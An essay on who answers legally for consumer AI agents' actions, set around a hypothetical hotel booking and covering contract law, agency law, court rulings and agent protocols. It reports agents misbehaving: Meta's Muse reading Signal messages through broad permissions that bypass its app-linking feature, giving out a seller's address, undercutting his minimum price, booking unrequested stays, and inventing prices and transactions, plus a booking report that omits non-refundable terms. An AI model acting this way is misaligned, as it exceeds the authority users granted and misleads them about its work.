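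The ruling's emphasis on which computer contacts Amazon also makes it a poor guide to other products. Comet runs on the customer's machine, but Muse and OpenAI's dots run on cloud computers that the provider owns or controls, so their requests to a shop come from the provider's side. After the ruling, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advised developers, in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. If courts follow the ruling's approach, a customer could type the same request into Comet and Muse and get the same paper towels, but only with Comet would it be settled that the customer was the one who accessed the shop's website. That difference may make sense in a law about computer break-ins, but it has little to do with who should answer for a bad purchase.

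Courts have struggled for years to decide whether the user or the provider of an automated service is the one acting. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a case about Cablevision's video recording service, in which the court decided that the customers had made the copies because they pressed the button. In a 2007 case, however, Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman reads the case, the brokers operated the software themselves, but RMG kept helping, for instance by relaying their purchase requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. He suggests that a provider that does enough for its users crosses an undefined and "currently invisible" line and becomes the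 actor. A provider that picks the shop, the product and the terms does more for its users than RMG did, though RMG also helped brokers get around a block.

Goldman also writes that if the ruling treats users as the ones who accessed Amazon's store, Amazon can try to enforce its terms against them. He wonders whether it could even bring computer-access claims. Perplexity presented its victory as one for users' rights, but treating an agent's actions as the user's, which protects users' choice of software, could also expose them to lawsuits.

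### When software makes a contract

Whether the user owes what the agent agreed to is a separate question of contract law, and American law has had an answer for a quarter of a century. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in some form. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a human reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or read the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one.

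Section 14 therefore defeats the objection that there was no contract because nobody read the hotel's terms, but it does not establish whose contract it is. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which is close to circular. The official comments fill the gap with the tool view, which treats the actions of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. The federal law on electronic signatures, passed in 2000, protects contracts made by electronic agents only where the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, and it gives no test for attribution.

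The drafters described programs that stay within their preset instructions, but noted in the comments that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act autonomously and change their own instructions. They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. They did not explain whether a more autonomous agent would still bind its user in the same way.

The Act may not govern the Lisbon booking, since the hotel is in Portugal. If it did, the user would probably have a contract with the hotel, because the user switched the agent on for this purpose and allowed it to complete a booking. The agent broke one of the user's conditions, but the hotel could not have known about that condition. The rules on an agent's authority determine how far such a private limit restricts what it can agree to.

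Section 10 of the Act also protects a human who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system. Suppose someone booking a hotel types 22 nights instead of 2, and the site charges the card at once without showing the order again. The customer can get out of the booking by telling the hotel promptly, following its reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not using the room. The site cannot remove this right in its terms.

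The rule fits the Lisbon case badly. It covers an error "made by the individual", and the user's instruction contained no error. The user could reply that if the agent's act counts as the user's, so should the agent's mistake. That seems fair, since people who are bound by what their software does should also have the protection they would get by acting themselves. But the Act distinguishes between individuals and electronic agents, so a court may not accept the argument. The user would also need to show that the site offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. If the site displayed the terms and a summary before payment, it gave the agent that chance, and the agent went ahead. The Act then leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps when the other side neither knew of the mistake nor caused it.

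The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed surprising behaviour more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one covers systems, including those that use AI, that can act without a human reviewing each step. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The Lisbon user seems to fit this description because they used the agent to book a room. But the rule again depends on the word "uses", and it does little to help a court choose between a user and the company that runs the agent.

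Unlike the American Act, the Model Law has a separate provision on unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, that this person did not expect it. Suppose an agent books 40 identical rooms for one guest within a minute. The guest could not reasonably have expected that, and the hotel should have realized it was a mistake, so the guest could probably refuse to pay for 39 of the rooms.

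The Lisbon user would probably fail on the second condition, because hotels sell non-refundable rooms every day and nothing about this booking would have looked strange to the hotel. The provision helps against errors that are visible from outside. When an agent drops one of the user's three requirements, only someone who has seen the original instruction could notice the error, and the hotel hasn't seen it.

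This result is hard on the user but fair to the hotel, which sold an ordinary room on ordinary terms. If hotels had to refund every guest whose software had ignored a private instruction, they could not rely on any booking made by an agent. The user has a stronger claim against the company whose system dropped the condition, but that claim falls outside the contract between guest and hotel.

### Companies that blame their own software

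The tool view can also work against a company. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after the trip. The airline refused because its policy did not allow this. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with the correct policy.

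Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fare, plus interest and fees.

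The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and a customer had lost money by relying on one. It did not hold that the chatbot had changed the fare rules or made a new contract, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case is still a useful comparison for AI agents. An agent speaks for the user when it deals with the hotel, but when it reports back to the user, it is the provider's service making a statement to the provider's customer, as the chatbot was. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the provider should be responsible for that statement.

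In the Lisbon case, though, this would help the user only a little. Moffatt relied on the chatbot before buying the tickets, whereas the Lisbon agent announced the booking after it had paid, so the announcement did not cause the purchase. The announcement would matter if, say, the hotel allowed free cancellation for the first 24 hours and the user missed that deadline because the agent had reported that all was well.

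California has since barred one version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants therefore cannot use Matthias's responsibility gap in its most direct form, by claiming that nobody is responsible because the machine acted on its own.

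The bill creates no new right to compensation, so a plaintiff still needs a claim under some other law, such as negligence or breach of contract. Defendants keep their other defences, and can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether other people were at fault. The provider in the Lisbon case could not defend itself by saying that its agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that it had tested the agent carefully or that the booking site had hidden the cancellation terms.

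The words "developed, modified, or used" also cover individuals. If Amazon sued a customer over harm caused by an agent the customer had sent into its store, the customer would be a defendant who had used AI, and could not argue in defense that the agent had picked Amazon by itself. The bill keeps anyone from blaming the software, but it does not specify which of the people and companies behind the software is responsible.

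### Dividing responsibility among suppliers

Mark Burgess, a computer scientist who has worked on autonomous software since the 1990s, offers a method for making that choice. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from what he calls promise theory. The theory's basic rule is that nobody can promise anything on behalf of anyone else, because each party controls only its own behaviour. A "promise" here is any signal of what something will do, so a door handle's shape counts as a promise that it will open the door.

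From this he derives the "Downstream Principle". In any exchange, the recipient decides whether to accept something, and so is responsible for accepting it. On this view, the catcher decides whether a ball is caught, though most people think the thrower does. A customer who depends on an unreliable supplier is likewise responsible for finding a second one.

Burgess then follows a request through an agent's loop. He uses "AI agent" to mean only the ordinary program code around the language model, often called the wrapper. Most of the responsibility falls on the wrapper because it receives the output of both the model and the tools. Burgess argues that the wrapper did not have to follow the model's recommendation, however inappropriate it was, and that the wrapper is also responsible for rejecting any false result a tool returns.

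The table applies his division to the Lisbon booking.

| Part of the system | Responsible for, according to Burgess | In the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Accepting a prompt and responding to it | Recommended a room without the right to cancel |
| Wrapper | Acting on the model's reply, using tools and accepting their results | Sent the booking and the payment without checking the third condition |
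| Booking site's tools | Deciding which requests to allow, and doing what they advertise | Offered no search field for cancellation, but listed the room's terms correctly |
| Owner of the agent | The agent as a whole | The agent provider, if it counts as the owner |
| User | Choosing to use the service at all | Gave three clear conditions and let the agent pay |

This answer is more precise than "the user did it" because it identifies a step where someone could have stopped the error. A few lines of ordinary code in the wrapper could have compared the room's cancellation terms with the instruction before paying. This answer also shows why a provider shouldn't simply pass a complaint on to the developer of the model it licensed. The provider may have a claim against that developer, but the provider chose to act on the model's output.

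The same principle can also shift responsibility from the provider to the user, who receives the final result. Burgess writes that the wrapper is ultimately responsible for shielding the user from harm, but also that the user has the final responsibility for choosing to use the service. He accepts that terms and conditions can transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, except for serious bugs, even though people agree to such terms with little thought and then forget them. A provider could quote that passage against the Lisbon user.

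The argument's weak point is its assumption that whoever receives something is free to refuse it. The wrapper had the hotel's terms and could have rejected the room, but the user received only a message that the booking was complete, after the money had gone. It makes sense to hold recipients responsible for accepting a result when they can inspect it first, but an agent that pays without asking takes that opportunity away. Burgess leaves room for this objection by allowing that a negligent policy for offering or accepting a service could shift the balance of blame. A provider that lets its agent pay without checking the terms might have such a policy.

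Burgess's division also depends on who owns the agent, which is hard to say for a consumer product. A ChatGPT subscriber pays for a dot and directs it, but OpenAI writes and runs the software. Burgess's paper is a theoretical argument with no court cases or experiments behind it, and he expects many disputes to end in a compromise between several parties. Working out each supplier's share could easily cost more than the $380 a user is trying to recover. It would be more practical for the user to claim the whole amount from the agent provider, and for the provider to recover what it can from its suppliers, but none of these attribution rules alone gives the user that right.

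## What the user has allowed the agent to do

The Lisbon user allowed the agent to book a room with a right to cancel, but the agent booked one without it. In legal terms, the agent exceeded its authority, meaning what the user had allowed it to do, including any limits and conditions. Judges developed the rules on authority for people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and shop assistants. The same rules help determine which of an AI agent's actions its user has to accept.

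### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. US courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which summarizes case law but is not a statute. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act in that way. The belief must rest on the principal's "manifestations", meaning words or conduct that convey what the principal wants, so a wish the principal keeps private doesn't count.

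Actual authority also covers steps the principal never mentioned but the job requires. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, uses the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes. That person doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but couldn't reasonably take the request as permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The principal is then bound, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains. Suppose a shop owner puts an assistant behind the till but privately forbids discounts. A customer who gets 10% off can probably keep the bargain, because the owner gave customers reason to think that the assistant could agree prices. Apparent agency can never arise solely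 from the acts of the supposed agent, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*. A stranger who merely claims to work for the shop therefore cannot sell its stock.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. The law then treats the act as if the agent had been authorised from the start. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision by someone who knows all the relevant events. Under the case law quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a Californian jury instruction, a principal also cannot split a transaction and accept only the benefits.

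### What a software permission leaves out

Consumer agents usually ask for permissions, which determine what they can reach, such as a mailbox, a marketplace account or a card. Muse's users, for example, decide which apps it can access and can withdraw that access at any time, according to NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Apologises For "Dumb Joke"* (2026). But a permission doesn't specify what the access is for. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the law professor Noam Kolt, quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who says that people entrusted with power are allowed to use it for fewer purposes than they could.

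Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes an example of this difference at Meta. An employee wrote in a post that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and that she had never given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

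Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools. In both cases, it bypassed Meta's "Connector" feature for linking apps and used permissions from the initial setup, The Straits Times reported. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Because the testers had asked for the messages, the test did not measure how often Muse reads them without being asked.

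Meta replied that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the employee's complaint. Someone might let an agent read notifications so that it can mention a delivery. A sensible human assistant given the same access wouldn't take it as a request to follow private conversations.

### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the sale as an experiment. Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived late at night, within a day of Muse taking over. Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but Robb did not know about the visit.

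Robb later learned that Muse had been able to share his pickup address because he had chosen an "always allow" setting when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained the address. He told the Associated Press, in a story published by the Los Angeles Times, that he had expected Muse to check with him before it accepted offers or shared the address. In a separate sale, Muse apparently suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error but did not comment further.

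A court in Toronto would apply Canadian law, but the American tests still help separate the steps. The table gives the most likely answers based on the reported facts.

| What Muse did | Actual authority? | Could the buyer rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an offer for the keyboard | Arguable: depends on what "always allow" covered | Probably |
| Gave out the address | Arguable: a pickup needs an address, but also a time that suits the seller | Yes, as directions to the pickup |
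| Wrote "Yep, I'm here!" | No | Yes, as a reason to wait at the door |
| Suggested a price $100 below the minimum | No | Probably, if it amounted to a firm offer |

The accepted offer is the hardest of these to judge. If Robb had asked a friend to sell the keyboard and said there was no need to keep checking with him, the friend could reasonably have accepted a fair price. Robb's expectation that Muse would ask first wouldn't matter unless he had conveyed it. But "always allow" could mean that Muse may always make deals, or only that it may always open Marketplace, and a careful agent would treat only the first meaning as permission to sell without asking. A principal can fairly bear the risk of an unclear instruction because they normally choose its words. Since this setting came with the product, it would be fairer for Meta to bear that risk.

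Sharing the address was a normal part of a pickup sale, but a sensible assistant would first have found out when Robb was at home. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a principal who delegates a task may not have authorised the agent to share the information it involves. They argue that a human can often tell whether sharing is allowed from how sensitive the information is, while an AI agent may need clear instructions. The message at the door is easier to judge, because Robb had given no sign that he wanted a stranger to believe he was waiting inside. The lower price broke an express instruction, and under the Restatement an agent has a duty to follow all lawful instructions.

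The buyers saw none of this. They saw messages from Robb's account, which he had connected to Muse, so their belief can be traced to his conduct. The doctrine still doesn't fit perfectly, because a buyer who thought Robb was typing had no belief about an agent's authority. The Restatement has a rule for a similar situation, in which the third party doesn't know that a principal exists. Such a principal cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than a third party would reasonably expect. By the same reasoning, Robb shouldn't be able to enforce a private minimum price against a buyer who accepted a lower one in good faith.

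Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, and Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps. Under the Restatement, a principal can end an agent's actual authority at any time by telling the agent, but apparent authority lasts as long as a third party can reasonably believe the agent still has permission to act. So a user who switches off an agent halfway through a sale should also write to the buyer.

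### Purchases that nobody requested

Robb had asked Muse to sell something, but the Meta employee whose Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay reported that it did so without permission. A stored card or connected account enables an agent to book, but is no sign that the user wants to travel. Muse had no actual authority to make the booking unless the employee had given it a wider task, such as organising a trip.

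The host could still have a good claim to the money. If the reservation came from the employee's own account, with a valid payment, the host had no reason to doubt it. The agent's lack of actual authority would therefore help the employee mainly in a claim against Meta, but Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for the agent's actions, according to The Straits Times.

Other employees reported that Muse had told them about transactions that never took place. A Meta spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples Reuters had collected "isolated incidents" and said the company tests its products extensively and keeps improving their protections. He also said many of the messages that seemed to come from other people's accounts were hallucinations, text the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether bank balances Muse had sent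 one employee were real.

The evidence doesn't show how common such errors are. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts, many from a group where employees report problems, while millions of people have downloaded Muse. Meta may be right that these cases are rare, but that doesn't affect whether the Airbnb booking was authorised, which is what matters to the person billed for it.

### The Lisbon booking under the same tests

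The Lisbon agent had actual authority only to book a room that met all three of the user's conditions. The user had stated the cancellation condition, so no reasonable agent could have believed that the user wanted a non-refundable room. The $380 price was within the user's limit, but that didn't give the agent permission to ignore the cancellation condition.

The hotel would probably win on apparent authority. It received a guest's name and a valid payment for an ordinary room, which the user had made possible by storing a card and letting the agent complete the booking. The user's best reply is that everything the hotel saw came from the agent, and an agent cannot create its own apparent authority. But if courts accepted that argument, a hotel could hardly trust any booking made through an intermediary. A court would more likely hold the user to the contract, either on apparent authority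 or by treating the agent as the user's tool. Payment law separately determines whether the user's bank must refund a charge that exceeded the agent's authority.

Ratification matters once the agent reports back. Suppose the agent reports that it has booked two nights for $380, under budget, and the user replies "Great, thanks". This reply doesn't ratify the booking, because the user doesn't yet know about the cancellation terms. If the user discovers them the next day and keeps the room anyway, they accept the whole deal and can't later insist on a right to cancel. The agent provider could then argue that the user had approved the mistake as well. The agent's message made this problem worse by leaving out the cancellation terms. As Kolt explains, the Restatement requires agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. A human travel agent who noticed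 the error and reported only the price would have broken that duty too.

The Lisbon case is simpler because the user stated the condition. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by the US law firm Goodwin, describes a harder one. An agent books a flight that meets every criterion the user selected but leaves only one hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The Restatement supports this argument, since an agent has to infer reasonably what the principal wants. But some travellers would accept a tight connection to save $200. Goodwin expects such disputes to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

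### Should the user approve every purchase?

The usual remedy is to make the agent ask before it pays. The user's approval gives the agent clear authority for whatever the user has seen. Asking first would probably have prevented the keyboard incident, because a message such as "Accept this offer and send the buyer your address?" contains what Robb objected to. It would also have stopped the unrequested Airbnb booking.

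Approval is a much weaker safeguard when the screen leaves out the error, as it could with the Lisbon room's cancellation terms. The screen can also show wrong details. Some Meta employees reported that Muse had made up prices for products they bought, which cost them money. An approval screen should therefore take its facts directly from the merchant's system rather than from the language model's summary.

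Approval also takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use an agent. Kolt says the same of any agent that keeps asking its principal for clarification, and Goodwin concludes that reviewing the terms before every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive. Whether a check is worthwhile depends partly on the price. Suppose three purchases in 100 go wrong, each error costs the user the full price, and a careful check takes three minutes and catches every error. For a $380 hotel room, the check saves $11.40 on average, which many people would consider worth three minutes. For a $15 phone cable, it saves 45 cents. A user who has to approve both will probably stop reading carefully, or look for a setting like the one Robb chose.

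Kolt also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who consider it circular to rely on people to supervise systems designed to outperform them. This objection is weaker for shopping than for tasks like medical diagnosis, because most users who are shown the term "non-refundable" can understand it as well as a machine can.

Tapping "yes" to a mistaken purchase would weaken the user's position in a dispute with the hotel, because the user has personally approved it. In a dispute with the agent provider, agency law suggests that the user's responsibility is narrower, because ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. The Restatement similarly limits when a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The agent must have disclosed every fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the decision, and the consent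 must concern a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction.

Neither rule was written for approval screens, but together they suggest that it is fair to treat a tap as agreement only to what the screen showed. If the Lisbon user had tapped "yes" below "You asked for free cancellation, but this room cannot be refunded", the user would have changed the instruction and could not fairly blame the provider. A user who saw only the hotel's name, two nights and $380 has not agreed to give up the right to cancel. Tapping "always allow" is also weak evidence of consent to a particular deal, because it doesn't specify which deals it covers.

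The user engaged the agent partly to read the hotel's terms, and the provider's system already held both those terms and the user's instruction. A provider might reply that the terms were one click away and that adults should read what they buy, which is reasonable to expect of someone who books a room personally. Gabison and Xian mention a principle from the economics of law that places liability on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply. Comparing the terms with the instruction automatically costs the provider almost nothing per booking, while the user would have to read the terms of every hotel.

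With a better design, the agent would ask the user less often but at more useful moments. It could buy without asking when the merchant's own data confirmed every condition, and stop when a condition failed or the data was missing. A signed mandate could record the conditions so that ordinary software can check them. Goodwin recommends pausing for unusual merchants and amounts, warning users about unfavourable terms before payment, and recording what the user actually reviewed, since a checkbox alone isn't enough. These measures would have caught the Lisbon error. They would be less reliable for the one-hour connection, because the software has no stated condition to check it against.

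### Where the comparison with human agents breaks down

Economists have a related idea, the principal-agent problem. Someone who delegates a task can't see everything the agent does, and the agent may want something different. An employer, for example, can't easily tell whether a salesperson on the road is working hard. Kolt applies this theory and agency law to AI agents. He finds familiar problems with information the agent has and the user lacks, the extent of the agent's authority, whose interests it serves, and its use of other agents.

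The last of these could easily have caused the Lisbon mistake. An AI agent can pass parts of a job to other agents, and a condition can get lost at each handover. Under the Restatement, a human agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Gabison and Xian add that a person might supervise only the agent at the top, while the agents below it deal with each other unobserved.

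Kolt is more sceptical about the traditional solutions. Employers motivate people with bonuses and the threat of dismissal, but software doesn't, by default, value money or fear losing its job. Developers might build agents that care about their own finances, but this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. They might motivate a dishonest broker to serve the client, but AI agents often fail because they lack competence. For example, a commission would not have made the Lisbon agent notice the cancellation terms.

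Monitoring is more promising, but people can't follow thousands of rapid actions. Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors and warns that they can fail in the same ways. Meta uses such a monitor, Sentinel, which has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. If Sentinel was working as Meta describes, it approved the message containing Robb's address. It may have done so because it checked only whether Muse had permission to share the address, and not whether Robb wanted a visitor that night.

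Gabison and Xian warn that a user, as principal, could be liable to third parties for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. If Robb's buyer had spent $60 on a taxi, the buyer might have argued that Robb was careless to leave the sale to Muse. Gabison and Xian expect an agent that books a holiday to need less supervision than one that designs a public library and orders the materials. But their analysis assumes that the principal has enough control over the agent to be liable for its acts, which is doubtful for a consumer who can't inspect or change the software. They acknowledge that users may be badly placed to spot defects. They wrote in April 2025, before the mass launch of consumer agents, and relied on laboratory findings and hypothetical cases.

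A more basic difficulty is that agency is a relationship between persons who both agree to it. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent even when it works as an intermediary. Gabison and Xian likewise argue that current AI agents cannot truly consent. The test for actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and Kolt notes that researchers still can't reliably determine what an AI agent "knows". A court could avoid that problem by asking what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same instruction. This would make the test usable, but the software still wouldn't be a person with a duty to obey the user.

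*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, reports that legal scholars have proposed changing the law to recognise programs as agents. It also criticises this debate for relying heavily on the common law, the tradition of England and the United States, and leaving out other legal systems. This criticism applies to the Lisbon hotel, because Portugal has a civil-law system based on written codes.

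Under existing law, the hotel could hold the user to the booking as if the software were an authorised agent, even though the software owes the user none of the duties that a human agent would. Agency law could fill this gap if it treated the agent provider, not the software, as the user's agent. A company is a legal person, so it can agree to act for someone and owe them obedience. But the user would have to show that the provider had agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control, and a provider can deny this in its terms.

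## What is still owed after the booking is made

The Lisbon agent finishes its work when the hotel's confirmation number arrives, but the main obligations from the booking remain. The hotel has to provide a room, and the user has to pay the card bill. An obligation is something one party owes another, and it lasts until the party who owes it performs or breaks it, or someone cancels it.

### The six parts of a commitment

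Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs deal with each other, call such obligations commitments. Munindar Singh analysed them in 1999, and Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti applied them to messages between agents in 2004. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, draw on both to write a commitment as a tuple, which is a list with a fixed order:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

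A debtor owes a creditor an action within a set time once a condition is met, unless the debtor is released. Suppose a plumber promises to repair a customer's boiler within two days of any call. The plumber is the debtor, the customer is the creditor, and the call is the condition. Once the customer calls, the plumber owes the repair within two days, unless the customer releases the plumber by saying that the boiler works again.

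Older standards for messages between programs defined a message's meaning by what the sender privately believed or intended. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) recounts Singh's objection that no outsider could check this. But anyone can check whether a commitment was kept, such as whether a booked plumber came. A commitment also differs from a promise in Burgess's sense because it has a creditor who can complain.

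### What the Lisbon booking leaves behind

The table sets out four duties connected with the Lisbon booking in this form.

| Debtor | Creditor | Condition | Action | Time window | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | User | The user arrives | Provide the room | The two booked nights | The user gives up the room |
| User | Bank | The bank sends the bill | Pay the $380 | By the due date | The bank cancels the charge |
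| Agent provider, if it owes this duty at all | User | The booking is complete | Tell the user that the room is non-refundable | While the user can still act on it | The user already knows |
| Hotel, if it had sold a cancellable room | User | The user cancels by the day before arrival | Return the $380 | Within a few days | The user decides to stay after all |

The last row is a commitment that the user asked for but the hotel never made, because the agent made a mistake. Software that only monitored existing commitments would not have detected the mistake, since no commitment had been broken.

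Other duties can arise later. Suppose the trip falls through and the user tells the agent to ask for a refund. On 3 March the hotel replies that the rate is non-refundable, but it will return the $380 within 14 days if it resells both nights. The agent passes this on and its task ends.

The hotel now has a commitment to the user, though it doesn't yet owe any money. On 6 March another guest books the room, which meets the condition and gives the hotel until 20 March to pay. If the hotel pays by then, it has fulfilled its commitment. The user could also release the hotel, for example by accepting a credit for another stay. If the hotel has neither paid nor been released by the end of 20 March, it has broken its commitment.

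Only the hotel knows that it resold the room. The user has to remember the offer, ask whether the condition has been met, and count 14 days from a date that the hotel may not have mentioned. A human assistant would probably set a calendar reminder. The agent will do so only if its provider has given it a way to act again later and the model uses it.

### The argument that duties get lost

The case against today's agent frameworks consists of four premises and a conclusion:

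1. Transactions create duties that outlast the tool call.
2. Someone must track these duties, or nobody will notice when a debtor fails to perform them.
3. Agent frameworks record tools, permissions and messages, but they have no place for a debtor, a deadline or the performance of a duty.
4. Users who delegate a task stop tracking it themselves.
5. Duties therefore lapse and nobody answers for them.

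Purchases create lasting duties, but an agent doesn't need to track all of them, because creditors usually keep track of what others owe them. The bank will send its bill whether or not the agent has a record of the booking. The duties most at risk are those owed to the user, such as the refund after a resale, because the user may be relying on the agent to follow up.

The premise about users is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Matt Robb, who let Muse sell his keyboard, didn't know a buyer was on the way to his home. This fits the premise, but it is only one case, and he had expected Muse to check with him. An agent could also have the opposite effect if it showed users a list of open bookings and refunds they would never have compiled themselves. To test the premise, researchers would have to compare how often people miss deadlines with and without an agent.

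The premise about agent frameworks is easier to check because the main protocols publish their specifications.

### What MCP and Agent2Agent record

The version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released on 28 July 2026 removed sessions, which had linked a series of requests between the same two systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the information needed to handle it, so any of a company's servers can answer without a record of earlier requests, which makes large services easier to run. A server that needs to link requests can issue a reference number, which the language model sends back with its next request. The agent or the hotel's own system therefore has to keep any record of an earlier booking.

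MCP does have features that help before a purchase. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification lets the model choose which tools to call, but recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. A tool can carry a hint that it only reads data or that it may destroy something, and an app can use these hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Under the July version, a server can also respond to a request with a question, so a hotel's server could check that the user wants a non-refundable room before it takes the money. That would have prevented the Lisbon mistake, but it wouldn't help anyone keep track of a refund promised later.

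MCP's long-running tasks come closest to a record of an obligation. They are an optional extension for jobs that take too long for an immediate answer, such as converting a video. The server returns a task with an ID, and the agent's software repeatedly checks its progress. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the record contains a status, an optional message, creation and last-update times, a suggested interval between checks, and a "time to live".

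The time to live determines how long the server has to keep the record of a task. Once it runs out, the server may delete the task. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) uses a time to live of five minutes in a demonstration. A server can also set no limit, but the record still doesn't include a deadline for the work.

The word "completed" is also misleading, because it applies whenever the tool call returns a result, even one that reports an error. "Failed" is only for faults in the protocol's own communication. An agent can ask to cancel a task, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and may finish the work anyway. The July version also removed the function for listing tasks. As Vaswani explains, a list could reveal one customer's tasks to another, and without sessions there was no natural way to limit it to the right customer. As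 a result, an agent that loses a task's number cannot ask the server which tasks are still open.

Agent2Agent keeps somewhat more information about tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists managing collaborative tasks as a goal. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, says a task has an identification number, a link to its context, a state, a history and results. The foundation also says that agents can list their tasks and that a task can be marked "rejected". This option makes accepting a task closer to a commitment, because the agent has at least had the chance to refuse.

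The table compares both kinds of task with the parts of a commitment.

| Part of a commitment | MCP task | Agent2Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | No field | No field, though a separate "Agent Card" describes the agent doing the work |
| Creditor | No field | No field |
| Condition | No field | No field |
| Action | Found in the original tool call | Found in the task's history |
| Time window | No deadline, only a lifetime for the record | No field |
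| Release | A cancellation request that the server may ignore | A "canceled" state |
| Performance | "Completed" when the call returns, even with an error | "Completed" when the agent finishes the task successfully |

Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, lists "completed" as a terminal state, meaning that the task has ended. A booking task would normally reach this state when the confirmation arrives, weeks before the guest's stay begins.

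A hotel could instead leave the task at "working" until the guest checks out, so that the task covers the whole obligation. But neither protocol requires this, and the hotel's own system would decide when the task was complete. There is no deadline field, so a refund a month late would look the same as one the hotel is still processing on time.

The premise therefore holds for these two protocols, but it doesn't establish that duties get lost. Both protocols can carry a message that contains an obligation, as email does in everyday business, but they don't mark the obligation in a form that any other program could find and check. Whether a duty gets lost depends on what the agent provider and the merchant build on top of the protocols.

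### A comparison of five protocols

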